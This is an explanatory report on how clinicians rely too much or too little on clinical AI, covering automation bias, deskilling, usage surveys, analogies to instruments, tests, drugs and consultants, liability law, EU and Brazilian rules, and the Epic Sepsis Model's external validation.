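# Clinician skill and over-reliance when using AI in clinical decisions

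## What clinical AI does and what counts as over-reliance

Clinical AI is software, built by machine learning, that gives a clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a suggestion about a patient. Developers supply past examples, such as scans that radiologists have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its output fits them, so developers don't have to write the decision rules by hand. Hospitals use this software to read images and to warn of deterioration. Since about 2023, clinicians have also asked questions of large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply. In nearly all of these uses, a clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it.

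A clinician decides whether to act on the software's output, and can err in two ways. Clinicians over-rely on the software when they follow it into an error they would have avoided alone, and under-rely on it when they dismiss a correct output and persist in their own mistake. Much of the vocabulary for both comes from psychologists' research on autopilots and other automation, which began well before hospitals bought AI.

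### Image detection, risk prediction and LLM advice

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) classifies clinical AI tools, including scheduling tools and symptom checkers for patients, by what they do. The AI used in decisions about an individual patient is mostly image detection, risk prediction or LLM advice.

Image detection software looks for patterns in medical images. One common product checks chest CT scans for signs of pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung. If it finds any, it flags the scan and moves it to the top of the radiologist's worklist, and the radiologist then reads it. Other products, known as computer-aided detection (CADe), mark the suspicious area itself, either on a still image or on live video during a colonoscopy.

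Risk prediction software uses data in the patient's record to estimate the chance of a future or developing event. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have installed, combines measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results into a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has set, staff receive an alert.

Clinicians get advice from an LLM by asking it a question. On OpenEvidence, a platform that US clinicians use heavily, a doctor might ask which anticoagulant suits a patient with failing kidneys and get a written answer with references. *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, 2026) contrasts this exchange with newer "agentic" systems. An agent takes a broad instruction, such as managing a patient's hypertension, splits it into subtasks, and then opens records or calculates scores on its own. The clinician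 using an agent has to supervise a series of actions as well as check text.

### What "adaptive" and "probabilistic" mean

Writers often distinguish clinical AI from older equipment by calling it adaptive and probabilistic. Each word refers to several properties, and few products have all of them.

"Adaptive" can mean that a system learns in use, so that the patients it processes change how it handles later ones. Many people picture this meaning, but it is the rarest in practice. Manufacturers have traditionally sold medical devices "locked", with the software's internal settings fixed between updates. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that regulators wrote their rules for such static products, not for models that may change after installation. It is less certain how many devices now on sale are still locked, and a clinician who needs to know can ask the vendor.

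A system is also adaptive if the vendor replaces or retrains it. The screen may look the same on Tuesday as on Monday while the software behind it has changed. (Accuracy can also shift because the patients, the equipment or local practice have changed. The general term for any such change in accuracy is drift.)

An LLM's answer depends on how the user words the question, so naming a suspected diagnosis may produce a different answer from listing only the findings. Cao therefore counts writing precise, context-rich instructions among the basic skills that clinicians need for safe use.

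"Probabilistic" is ambiguous too. It can describe a system that states a likelihood, such as a 20% risk of sepsis, or one whose answers vary between runs on the same input. LLMs usually vary this way because they build a reply one fragment at a time and choose each fragment by a weighted random draw. Two colleagues who type the same question may get different diagnoses, or the same ones in a different order.

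| Property | Image detection | Risk prediction | LLM advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns in use | Rarely | Rarely | Not usually from a single conversation |
| Changes with vendor updates | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes without notice to the user |
| Responds to the user's wording | No | No | Yes |
| States a likelihood | Sometimes; many products show only a mark or flag | Yes, or an alert derived from one | Only as part of its text |
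| Varies between runs on the same input | Normally no | Normally no | Yes |

Two entries in the table are easy to misread. A sepsis score may change from hour to hour as new measurements enter the record, but the same record would give the same score. When an LLM writes "about 20%", it generates that figure in the same way as the words around it, so the figure is not necessarily based on any count of patients.

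### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. In any system that flags patients based on a score, lowering the alert threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the system flags more patients both with and without the condition.

The Epic Sepsis Model is widely installed but performed poorly when researchers tested it at a large academic centre. They published their results in 2021, so the figures describe an older version. According to a summary by Abdelqader and colleagues, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of about 33%) but generated alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score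 than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The area under the curve measures discrimination, a model's ability to rank patients by risk. Calibration is the agreement between the model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk go on to have the event. Halving all of that model's probabilities would not change the order of the patients or the area under the curve. But about 20% of the patients now given a 10% risk would still have the event, and a doctor who treats only at 15% or above would not treat them. Abdelqader and colleagues call calibration at least as important as discrimination and say that developers and researchers frequently neglect it.

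### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and the clinician's own judgement or the available evidence would have led to the right decision. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right and the clinician's own judgement is wrong.

Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the software. A doctor who agrees with the software 95% of the time may be relying on it appropriately, if the software is right in those cases. If a doctor accepts a wrong answer that she would have reached on her own because the evidence pointed to it, she has made an error, but the software did not cause it. Agreement rates are therefore a poor measure of over-reliance. One needs to know whether the output was correct and what the clinician would have concluded without it, and nobody records the second in ordinary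 practice.

Over-reliance often stems from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking. This bias produces two types of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on a false suggestion. For example, a radiologist sees a flag for pulmonary embolism, mistakes a blurred vessel for a clot and recommends blood thinners. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist reads an unflagged scan faster than usual and misses a real clot. Errors of omission are harder for clinicians to notice because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

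The same tool can lead clinicians to trust it too much or too little. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a nurse who responds at two in the morning to the third sepsis alert of the shift and finds a patient who has no fever and looks well. A clinician who starts antibiotics because of the alert alone may be making an error of commission. But a clinician who has learned from repeated false alarms to dismiss the alerts will eventually dismiss a correct one.

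In a 1997 paper on humans and automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without considering how it affects the people involved. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, apply these categories to surgeons and attribute errors of both commission and omission to misuse.

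In a 2004 paper on designing automation for appropriate reliance, John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude, a belief about whether the automation will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A doctor may distrust an alert and still obey it because the ward is busy and an override requires a written reason. Another may think highly of a tool but never open it because it takes too long to load. Raising clinicians' trust is therefore a poor goal in itself. A better goal is calibrated trust, the term Vaishya and Vaish, following this line of work, use for confidence that rises and falls with what the system can do in the case at hand. "Calibrated" here describes the person, not the software's probabilities.

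Survey results give limited evidence of the gap between clinicians' attitudes to AI and their behaviour. Healio, a medical news company, surveyed more than 600 US health professionals and found that 70% use AI in their practice, while 81% report moderate to very low trust in it for professional purposes, according to Wyanoke Group's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026). The 81% includes people who reported moderate trust, so it doesn't measure distrust. The 70% who use AI don't necessarily rely on it, because a doctor can consult a tool and discard the answer.

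### Losing skills, or never gaining them

A separate worry is how using AI affects clinicians' skills over months and years. Deskilling means that a clinician loses an ability by relying on a tool to perform it. Never-skilling means that a trainee never acquires an ability because a tool performed it from the start. Mis-skilling means learning a wrong habit or belief from a tool's errors.

The best-known evidence for deskilling is a study of Polish endoscopists who found fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after their clinics introduced an AI tool. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports the study alongside similar results from other professions. For never-skilling, Vaishya and Vaish offer a hypothetical case in which a resident, a doctor in specialist training, plans the treatment of a complex fracture with software that at once supplies the classification, the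 anatomy and a fixation strategy. The resident may become very good at checking such answers without ever learning to produce them. Unlike an experienced surgeon, the resident also has few past cases to test the recommendation against.

These harms are related to over-reliance but distinct from it. A clinician can lose skill while following a tool that has always been right, and the loss matters when the tool is wrong or unavailable.

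### How many clinicians use AI, and what they fear

Nearly all recent figures on AI use come from the United States, and they differ mainly because the pollsters asked different questions. The most detailed come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February. Its headline figure of 81% covers "awareness or use" and includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. A smaller share, 72%, named at least one way they used AI themselves, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by various kinds of paperwork. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

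Later surveys give higher numbers. On 13 November, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported on a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, 89% of whom had used AI for work in the past year. Only 20% had received formal training in it. Among primary care doctors, 78% had used it to look up medications and 53% to review test results or images. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on a survey published a day earlier by Doximity, which runs an online network for physicians and offers its own AI tools. More than half of the US physicians surveyed said they use AI daily.

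Usage logs avoid the weakness of self-report. A study in the medical journal *JAMA*, described in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (15 October 2026), tracked the use of OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026, during which monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis alone for 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about topics outside their specialty. About 70% of surgeons' queries, for example, were on non-surgical topics, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* This matters for over-reliance because doctors know less outside their own field and are therefore less able to catch a wrong answer. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, but it did not fund the study.

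A Russian survey of 650 doctors came closer to measuring reliance. In Sostav's *75% врачей в России используют ИИ в работе* ("75% of doctors in Russia use AI at work", November 2026), 59% of the doctors said they had revised a decision at least once after consulting AI, but nobody checked whether the revisions were improvements.

In the most widely circulated survey figures on the loss of skills, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses said they were concerned. The figures come from the *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) by Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical software. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses on 11–14 March, so sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way for the doctors. In its press release of 2 June, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described deskilling as a growing overreliance that reduces clinicians' skills, which conflates a behaviour,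 overreliance, with its possible consequence, loss of skill.

Lenharo presented the 77% and 70% as clinicians' worry about losing their own skills, but the published question, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", did not specify whose skills. The American Medical Association asked about different groups separately and found that physicians worried more about trainees than about themselves. Overall, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. For current students and residents, 70% were somewhat or very concerned, compared with 28% for themselves (35% among those with less than ten years in practice). For trainees, the danger is as much never acquiring skills ("never-skilling") as losing them.

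## Is clinical AI an instrument like a surgical tool?

Doctors and executives often call clinical AI a tool, and many compare it to a stethoscope or a laparoscope (the camera that surgeons insert through a small cut). The comparison implies an argument about skill and blame. A scalpel does nothing on its own, so its results depend on the surgeon who holds it. She answers for the outcome, and if it is bad, she needs more practice. The hospital should also check her credentials before it lets her operate.

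If clinical AI is an instrument in this sense, over-reliance is mainly a fault in the user, and training should correct it. This conclusion holds only if the software shares the features of instruments that allow users to improve with practice.

### Who makes the comparison

Clinical AI is often compared to a stethoscope. Karen DeSalvo, speaking as Google's chief health officer, described an LLM as a "new stethoscope in my toolbox" in AusDoc's *Why doctors' diagnostic jobs are safe from the AI bot machine*. Ferreira, Menezes and colleagues, in *Medicine Beyond Machines* (2025), want doctors to use LLMs as a "cognitive stethoscope" that refines their reasoning. But they also raise an objection to the comparison: earlier instruments extended the doctor's senses, while an LLM acts on the doctor's thinking.

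In *"Care smarter" is the right goal*, Khalpey, a cardiothoracic surgeon who also works for an AI company, wants clinicians to be able to read a model the way they read an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels. He insists that the surgeon still makes the plan and answers for the result. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, between October 2023 and February 2024. One dermatologist similarly called AI "just another tool", but a harder one to interpret.

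Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, compared AI with laparoscopy to make a different point, that a profession can safely let an old skill go. He told Tanner (2026), for the 12 November Newsweek article *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that he used to worry that younger surgeons trained in laparoscopic and robotic methods would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because the technology can deal with many of those complications. He did not claim that results depend on the user's skill, so his comparison does not support the argument about practice and blame.

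### Where the comparison fits

There is good evidence that surgical results depend on the surgeon. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013), 20 Michigan surgeons each submitted a video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass, an operation for obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose video they were watching, rated each surgeon's technique from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients, adjusting for the patients' own risks. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. Death rates were 0.26% and 0.05% respectively.

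A letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that gastric bypass is a fairly standard operation and that the finding might not hold for others. It has held for some other operations. The review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* includes a 2015 study of operations to remove part of the colon, in which the complication rate was 8.7% for surgeons who passed a video assessment and 25% for those who failed.

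These studies are observational, and factors other than the operator also affect the result. AHRQ's *Safety culture and complications after bariatric surgery* describes a survey of nurses and surgeons at 22 Michigan hospitals. Hospitals with a stronger safety culture had fewer serious complications, and those where nurses thought teamwork was poor tended to have the most.

Practice improves skill, quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Effects of training in pairs versus training alone on reaching proficiency*, 30 medical students working alone repeatedly performed gastric bypasses on a virtual-reality simulator. Their average skill score rose from 74.8 on the first attempt to 87.1, 96.1 and 100.3 on the next three. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* reports that practising surgeons with low ratings for gastric bypass performed about 53 of the operations a year,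 while those with high ratings performed about 157.

Clinical AI resembles a surgical instrument in some of these respects. Its effect varies with the user. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a 2023 Harvard study in which AI helped some radiologists and hurt others. Clinical AI also has indications, meaning the patients and problems it suits. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues) gives the example of a surgeon who applies a risk score to an emergency trauma patient, although developers tested it on planned hernia repairs. The estimate may be badly wrong even though the software is working normally. Choosing the right patient for a tool is a skill that surgeons already learn for their instruments.

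Skill has limits even in surgery. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* compared patients one year after gastric bypass. Patients of the highest-rated surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight and patients of the lowest-rated 68.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Better technique prevented early complications but did not make the operation more effective. Similarly, the tested version of the Epic Sepsis Model missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and practice at reading its alerts would not have made it flag them. A nurse might still have recognised sepsis in those patients, but from her knowledge of the condition rather than her skill with the model.

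### Where the comparison breaks down

Practice works best on an instrument that stays the same. The students on the simulator repeated one operation on one machine, so what they learned on the first attempt still applied on the fourth. Clinical AI may change when a vendor updates it, and its accuracy may drift even without an update. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, told Rosenbluth that something as minor as new ceiling lighting can make an AI's results completely wrong (*¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, "Is AI making doctors worse?"). Surgical instruments wear out too, but a surgeon can usually feel a blade going blunt. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a hospital that doesn't audit its software may not notice a decline in accuracy until it has harmed a patient.

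Errors are also harder to see with clinical AI than with a surgical tool. If a surgical stapler misfires, the surgeon can often see the gap in the staple line. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of an LLM that invents a history of irregular heartbeat when summarising a patient's record. The invented line looks like all the others. They also imagine video software that is 98% accurate at identifying events during surgery but fails to detect bleeding behind surgical smoke. A surgeon who knew only the overall accuracy would not know about this failure.

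Older instruments have not always made errors obvious. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a 2003 report on laparoscopic gallbladder removal, in which surgeons injured the bile duct because they misread what they saw. The laparoscope worked, and the surgeons believed the anatomy was clear. The difference between surgical instruments and AI in this respect is one of degree, and a laparoscope is closer to AI than a scalpel is.

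Surgeons usually get feedback quickly, since bleeding shows within seconds and many complications appear within 30 days. Doctors using diagnostic software may wait months to learn whether it was right, or never find out. A missed tumour may be found at another hospital, and the radiologist who trusted the software's clear result may never hear of it. Treatment can also hide whether the software was right. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, the doctor may be unable to tell whether the treatment worked or the patient never had sepsis.

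Probabilities are harder still to learn from. Suppose a doctor sees 50 patients to whom the software gives a 20% risk of some event. If the software is well calibrated, she should expect ten of them to have the event, but in about 95 of every 100 such groups the number would fall between 5 and 15. Fifteen is also the number she should expect if the true risk were 30%. She therefore can't reliably tell from 50 patients whether the software is well calibrated or understates the risk by a third, but a hospital that pools thousands of cases can.

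Much clinical AI delivers an interpretation, such as "pulmonary embolism suspected" or a list of diagnoses in order of likelihood. With a scalpel, the surgeon decides where to cut, and with a stethoscope, the doctor decides whether a sound is a heart murmur. Ferreira and colleagues emphasise this difference. It matters most for over-reliance, because a clinician can accept a conclusion without doing the reasoning that would have exposed the mistake. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, can also do harm. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a surgeon who has settled on a first impression of the anatomy, dismisses a correct warning from the AI and cuts the common bile duct.

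Skill with one version of an AI system may not carry over to the next. Surgical skill does not always transfer between procedures either. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) compared 20 surgeons' skill ratings for gastric bypass with their results in sleeve gastrectomy, a related operation that removes most of the stomach. The top-rated quarter operated faster than the bottom quarter (76 minutes against 88), but their complication rate was no lower (5.7% against 5.5%, with 6.4% for the middle half). With only 20 surgeons and few complications in any group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that experience with one procedure qualifies a surgeon for a similar one.

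With AI, the user may not know that the task has changed. A surgeon who moves from bypass to sleeve gastrectomy knows it is a different operation, but a doctor may not be told that a chatbot has been updated, even though the update may have replaced the errors she had learned to expect with new ones. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that experience with surgical AI depends less on repetition than on certified training in where a system is known to fail, and they recommend credentials for specific tools. By the same reasoning, a credential should lapse, or at least come up for review, when the vendor changes the model substantially.

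The comparison suits some products better than others. CADe software that draws a box on live colonoscopy video is fairly similar to an instrument. Its settings are normally fixed between updates, the box prompts the endoscopist to look rather than giving a diagnosis, and the endoscopist can examine the spot at once, although no box alerts them to a growth the software missed. An LLM that suggests a diagnosis is much less like an instrument in all three respects.

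### Can doctors safely let old skills lapse?

Chehade's version of the comparison concerns what happens to the skills that a new instrument replaces. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, made a similar point to Rosenbluth after Polish endoscopists found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies once AI had arrived. He said technology has often made an old skill obsolete without harm. Eighteenth-century doctors examined the heart and lungs without a stethoscope, and although many doctors today would struggle to do so, patients are no worse off.

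Ahmad, who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, thinks AI is different from a surgical tool because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train an algorithm at one point in time, conditions change, and people have to notice when its answers get worse. He asked, in essence, how he would detect the errors if he lost his skills.

Their disagreement depends on whether a doctor needs the old skill to check the new tool. A doctor can tell whether a stethoscope works without putting an ear to the patient's chest. But to check whether CADe has missed a growth, an endoscopist has to be able to spot growths, which is the skill the software takes over. Laparoscopy is in between. Surgeons didn't need open surgery to judge whether the camera was working, but they did need it as a backup when an operation went wrong. By Chehade's account, losing that skill became safe only after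 the technology had improved enough to handle many of those complications. His evidence is one surgeon's recollection, and surgeons still have to convert some laparoscopic operations to open ones.

Wachter thinks the loss of skill can do harm now. He told Rosenbluth that even if the AI were perfect, a doctor who has grown used to it may move to one of the many hospitals that still lack it. He also doubted that doctors would notice their own decline, because it shows up only in data from thousands of procedures. He and Ahmad both think that doctors need the skill today, but they disagree about whether that will change. Ahmad's argument would stop applying only if something other than the clinician reliably caught the software's errors, such as a second independent system or routine checks against later test results.

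### Laboratory test, drug, consultant or trainee?

People have proposed other analogies for clinical AI, and each implies different duties.

| If clinical AI is like | The clinician should | The hospital should |
|---|---|---|
| A surgical instrument | Practise with it and hold the right credential | Supply sound equipment and check credentials |
| A laboratory test | Know its error rates and combine the result with the patient's prior risk | Check its accuracy regularly on local patients |
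| A drug | Use it for the approved purpose and watch for harm | Keep an approved list and monitor use |
| A consultant | Form a view, weigh the advice and record the reasons for the decision | Choose the adviser with care |
| A trainee | Check the work before it affects the patient | Limit what it may do unsupervised |

A laboratory test is the closest comparison for risk scores and image detection, because all three give results with known error rates. As with a laboratory test, a positive result from these tools means little unless the doctor knows the base rate, the share of similar patients who have the condition. In Berz's breast screening example, one woman in a hundred has cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it correctly flags 9 of the 10 with cancer and wrongly flags about 89 of the 990 without. A woman with a positive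 result therefore has about a 9% chance of having cancer, but a doctor who forgets the base rate may tell her it is 90%.

The analogy is weaker where the doctor and the software use the same data. A blood test usually adds a measurement that the doctor could not make at the bedside. Image software analyses the same scan as the radiologist, so a blurred vessel may cause both to make errors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a scan and a blood test. An LLM fits the analogy even less well, because it has no single error rate that covers every question a doctor might type.

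Drugs offer a precedent for using something without understanding how it works. Most doctors have not studied the trials behind each drug they prescribe. They can rely on a regulator having held the drug to clear standards of safety and efficacy, but, as Berz argues, approval of an AI device does not currently give comparable assurance. To fill part of this gap, Hashimoto and colleagues propose an AI "formulary", a list of approved tools modelled on those used in hospital pharmacy. A chief health AI officer would control the list and could withdraw a tool that performs poorly. Other staff would monitor the tools' daily use, much as clinical pharmacists monitor prescriptions. This moves work away from individual doctors, which is sensible because they can learn little about a tool from their own cases.

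AI differs from a drug in two important ways. Software may change after approval, while the chemical in a tablet stays the same. AI also affects patients mainly through what clinicians do with it, rather than by acting directly on the body, so testing the software alone leaves out the clinician's part in the treatment.

AI is like a consultant in that it offers a conclusion and may be right when the doctor is wrong. Some of the melanoma clinicians whom Partridge and colleagues interviewed used AI this way, as a second opinion on the few lesions they could not decide about. More often, experienced clinicians made their decision first and used AI as a "checker" to reassure themselves. Others imagined AI as an expert guide that inexperienced clinicians would consult before deciding. The interviewees recognised that novices have the most to gain from such a guide but are the least able to tell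 when it is wrong.

A human consultant can examine the patient, take a history and admit that a case is outside his field. One general practitioner told Partridge and colleagues that AI "can't put the lesion into the context of the patient". The consultant can also lose his licence or be sued. A doctor who defers to AI as she would to a senior colleague is assuming safeguards that the software lacks.

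A doctor who treats AI as a trainee, by contrast, assumes that its work needs checking. This suits drafts, and it also suits AI agents that open records and carry out several steps on their own, because a supervisor can let a trainee do more as the trainee proves reliable. But supervisors know roughly which mistakes trainees make, while Hashimoto and colleagues warn that AI errors are less regular than human ones and that LLMs in particular may make them with high confidence. Correcting a chatbot's answer also may not improve its later answers to other doctors.

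Supervision also normally assumes that the supervisor knows more. Tanner reports on a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched or surpassed doctors in tests that included emergency triage and choosing further investigations. Newer models are stronger. A doctor can still check a more capable system's facts and notice what patient information it lacks, but she can't assume it is wrong whenever its answer differs from hers.

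No single analogy covers all clinical AI. A laboratory test is the most useful analogy for a risk score, and a drug is the most useful one for a hospital deciding what to buy. For an LLM's advice, it is useful to think of both a consultant and a trainee, because the doctor should take the advice seriously but also verify it.

### Who answers for a mistake?

If clinical AI is an instrument like a surgical tool, the clinician using it is responsible for nearly everything. Many surgeons accept this responsibility. Hashimoto and colleagues report that surgeons in interview studies generally still saw themselves as "captain of the ship" when using AI. There is little legal precedent on AI itself, but in comparable cases courts have so far tended to hold doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, reasoning that a doctor must verify critical information independently.

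The developer and the hospital are also possible defendants, along with the clinician. A developer may be liable for a defective design, or for failing to warn that nobody has tested the product on certain patients. A hospital may be negligent if it buys an unsuitable system or fails to update it. A developer may try to pass on its share of the liability through clauses in the supply contract that disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the developer's losses.

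Berz examines what English negligence law would require of a doctor who disagrees with diagnostic AI, leaving out generative systems such as LLMs. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that an AI's better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it, because an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient.

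Berz argues that a doctor should have to justify rejecting an AI system's advice only if using the system was lawful and appropriate, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. A doctor who follows an endorsed system is, on the face of it, acting reasonably, but must still respect the system's stated limits. If a hospital or developer fails to keep or disclose records within its control, courts may draw conclusions against it. These are Berz's proposals for how courts should apply existing law, and no court has yet adopted them as a test for AI.

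In the United States, where juries decide many malpractice cases, researchers have tested how ordinary people might assign blame. A study in *NEJM AI* gave more than 1,300 participants hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest (Medicine@Brown, 2025). Participants blamed the radiologist more if an AI had detected what the radiologist missed, but they judged the radiologist less harshly when told the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (March 2026) summarises a later study in *Nature Health*, in which mock jurors' view of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed depended on how the hospital fitted AI into the reading process.

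Following the AI's advice seems to protect doctors. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an experiment in which US adults judged a doctor who had to choose a dose of chemotherapy. They judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's advice, especially when the AI recommended standard care. This was true even when the decision was wrong and harmed the patient.

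Participants in these experiments read a short case at home, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so the results are weak predictors of real verdicts. But doctors may respond to the risk they perceive. If a radiologist believes that a jury will punish her for overruling a correct flag but forgive her for accepting a wrong one, she has a reason to accept doubtful flags. Her patients would then undergo more unnecessary scans and treatment. Holding clinicians responsible for the outcome can therefore encourage over-reliance, contrary to what the instrument analogy suggests.

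The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, and the organisations that use it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, though a tired doctor may know about this bias and still fail to check the output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

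None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, the date Berz gives. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, including medical devices that an outside body must assess. A general chatbot that its developer does not market for medical use may fall outside these rules, even if a doctor consults it about a patient.

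Brazil's rules focus on the doctor. The Federal Council of Medicine, the CFM (2026), published its resolution on 27 February, and it took effect 180 days later, in late August. It covers both new systems and those already in use. Doctors may use AI only as support, must judge its suggestions critically and note its use in the patient's record, and remain fully responsible for their medical acts. The resolution protects them from blame for failures that are solely the system's if they can show they used it diligently. They may refuse to use a system or switch it off, and nobody may penalise them for departing from its advice if they act within technical and ethical standards. Hospitals may not impose targets that override doctors' decisions.

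This is close to the instrument analogy, with added protection for the user. The law firm Machado Meyer, in *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*, questions whether a medical council has authority to regulate how companies develop and govern AI. A columnist in the Brazilian newspaper GZH argues that the resolution gives doctors the right to disagree with the machine but can't give them the competence to do so. The resolution does entitle doctors to clear information about a system's purpose, limits, risks and scientific evidence, and requires them to keep up with its known weaknesses.

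## Checking the tool before use and after it changes

Even when doctors have a right to see the evidence for an AI system, someone still has to check whether it holds for local patients, and hospitals often don't. Abdelqader and colleagues write that most clinical AI tools in use never undergo systematic re-evaluation, and that most AI devices on the US market won authorisation with retrospective data from a single site. One doctor sees too few cases to measure how often a tool is right, so the institution has to do much of the checking.

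### What to know before relying on a tool

Clinicians need to know a tool's intended use, the patients its developers tested it on, the version in use, its local accuracy and its known failures. The intended use should include the action that a result calls for. Abdelqader and colleagues consider "predicts deterioration" too vague, because staff need to know whether to review the patient at the bedside, order a further test or arrange a transfer.

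What the developers trained the software to predict also matters, and it may differ from what the software's name suggests. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help with their care. Its developers trained it to predict future costs as a stand-in for future health needs. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. It predicted costs as designed, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would have missed the problem.

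The work divides roughly as follows.

| What to know | Institution | Individual clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Decide which patients and decisions the tool may serve, and what staff should do with a result | Confirm that this patient and this question fall within that use |
| Patients tested | Compare the study patients with local ones by age, sex, ethnicity, illness and care setting | Notice when a patient belongs to a group that nobody tested |
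| Version | Keep a dated log and announce changes in advance | Know where to find the current version |
| Local accuracy | Measure it before launch and at regular intervals | Ask for the figures and their date |
| Known failures | Maintain a list and investigate reports | Read the list and report new failures |

### The Epic Sepsis Model, 2018 to 2026

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a much lower figure of 0.63, based on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre from December 2018 to October 2019.

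Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, but only 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. When the researchers looked at what the model added to ordinary care, they found it had flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, to whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

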